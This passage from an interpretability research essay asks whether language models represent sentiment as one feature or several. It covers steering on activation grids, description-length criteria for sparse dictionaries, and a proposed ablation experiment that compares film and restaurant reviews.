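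| Vector that a later component uses | Response to f | Response to r |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1.33) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1.67) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0.33) | 1 | 1 |

A component with the third vector responds equally to both kinds of approval, so for that component sentiment is one feature. The first two vectors have a length of 1.67, so they also amplify interference from other features. Separating similar directions therefore increases interference, and a model would presumably learn to do it only if the distinction helped its predictions.

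Engels and colleagues moved an activation in Mistral 7B to a grid of positions in and around the circle that represents weekdays and recorded the model's answer at each. The answer depended mainly on the angle, so the model used both dimensions. The same method could test whether sentiment is one feature or many. A researcher could place activations on a grid in the plane spanned by the film and restaurant directions. If the answer changed only along one line in the plane, the model would be using one combination of the two directions. If it changed along one line for questions about films and another for questions about restaurants, the model would be using at least two combinations.

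The weakness of this criterion is that the choice of question can determine how many features it counts. "Is this review positive?" has one answer on one scale, so the last layers have to combine whatever approval features the model has. Nearly all the experiments by Tigges and colleagues tested one contrast of this type, such as "great" against "terrible". A fairer test would also ask what the reviewer liked, how strongly they felt and whether they would return. Even then, the count would include only the features the model uses to answer those questions, not all the features it represents.

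### Counting bits

The last criterion prefers the shortest accurate description. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse dictionary as a code for sending activations to someone else. If L latents are active out of D, and each value takes B bits, one token costs at most about

L(B + log₂ D)

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to state which latents are active. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and 7 bits per value, the total is 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly takes 5,376 bits, but this comparison favors the dictionary because it explains only 93% of the variance.

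At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied B by the logarithm instead of adding the two. The ordinary dictionary still gives the shortest description of the three, but by a much smaller margin.

Whether splitting a feature is an improvement can depend on whether we measure it by description length or by the sparsity penalty. In the earlier example of 100 texts, adding a third latent for praise of films reduced the number of active latents from 90 to 60. If we treat each latent as either on or off, the sum of their entropies is the average number of bits per text. The table compares those texts with another 100, of which 45 praise a film, 5 praise something else, 5 mention a film neutrally and 45 do neither.

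| Collection | Praise and film latents | With a latent for praise of films |
|---|---|---|
| Original 100 texts | 1.97 bits | 2.07 bits |
| Collection with more film praise | 2.00 bits | 1.57 bits |

In the original collection, the two latents that match the model's features give a shorter description than the combined latent. In the second, the combined latent gives the shorter description, although the model could be identical. Minimising description length therefore limits needless splitting, but the choice of latents still depends on how often people praise films in the collection.

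Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider hierarchical codes, which would first record whether a text contains praise and, if so, whether the praise is for a film. This takes 1.30 bits for the original collection, compared with 1.35 using separate latents for film praise and other praise. But a hierarchical code is never longer than the separate one, so its shorter length can't show that a model has a general praise feature.

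Which description is better also depends on how accurate it must be. One signed sentiment score takes about 8 bits, while three active latents from a set of 20 take about 34. The single score may predict whether the model will call a review positive just as well as the three latents do, and it would then be the better choice because it is much shorter. Predicting what the model will write about the food may require the extra 26 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the approach only on images of handwritten digits, where the shortest code used latents that looked like pen strokes instead of dots or whole digits. No one seems to have applied it to sentiment.

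### A proposed experiment on film and restaurant reviews

To test whether sentiment about films and sentiment about restaurants can be controlled separately, researchers could use film reviews and restaurant reviews, with equal numbers of positive and negative ones, matched for length and strength of opinion. Each review should cover only one subject, because in a review of both, a model with a single sentiment direction could keep the two opinions apart by storing them at different tokens.

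At each layer, a researcher would use half of the reviews to fit a film direction F and a restaurant direction R, each a difference in means scaled to length 1. If c is their cosine similarity, the two directions give three others:

shared direction = F + R

film-only direction = F − cR

restaurant-only direction = R − cF

The film-only direction is perpendicular to R, so removing it from an activation doesn't change the activation's score along R. In the earlier film and restaurant example, where the cosine similarity is 0.86, the film-only direction accounts for about a quarter of F's squared length.

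The researcher would then give the model the other half of the reviews and ask whether each is positive or negative. In separate runs, they would remove each of the three directions by setting the component along it to its average, calculated separately for film and restaurant reviews. Using separate averages leaves most of the information about the subject in place. Removing a direction is a better test here than adding one, because a model with two features could combine them to answer the question. Adding approval of a film might then make a restaurant review look positive too.

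| Direction removed | One sentiment feature | Separate features |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Large drop for both | Drop for both |
| Film-only | Little or no drop, the same for both | Drop for films only |
| Restaurant-only | Little or no drop, the same for both | Drop for restaurants only |

Even with a single feature, the film-only direction could cause a small drop in accuracy, because F and R are imperfect estimates and their difference may contain some real sentiment. That drop should be about equal for films and restaurants, so the gap between the two, in both directions, is the important result. With 1,000 test reviews of each type, a 5-point drop for one and none for the other would be a gap of about seven standard errors.

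Each removal needs controls that change the same activation by the same amount, using random directions and a direction for an unrelated contrast, such as past and present tense. The researcher should also fit two directions to random halves of the film reviews and remove the difference between them, to measure the effect of noise alone. A factual question about each review would show whether the removal has damaged the model's comprehension of it. It would be sensible to repeat the experiment with directions fitted by DAS, which worked much better than difference in means in the patching tests by Tigges and colleagues.

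The results for truthfulness and refusal make a mixed outcome plausible, in which removing the shared direction causes a large drop for both types of review and removing each of the others causes a smaller drop for only one type. The model could then have a general sentiment feature with additions for films and restaurants, or two separate features with similar directions. Testing which combinations of directions later layers use, with questions that require the model to distinguish approval of a film from approval of a restaurant, would help to decide between these explanations.

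The same reviews could test a sparse dictionary. A researcher would find latents that are active on praise of films but not of restaurants, and ablate them while the model judges film reviews. They would then subtract the shared direction from those latents' decoder vectors and repeat the ablation, as Chanin and colleagues did with the direction for a word's first letter. If the ablation no longer changed the judgement, the latents probably carried general sentiment that the dictionary had divided by subject. If it still changed the judgement, and the size-matched controls did not, the model would probably have a separate feature for approval of films.
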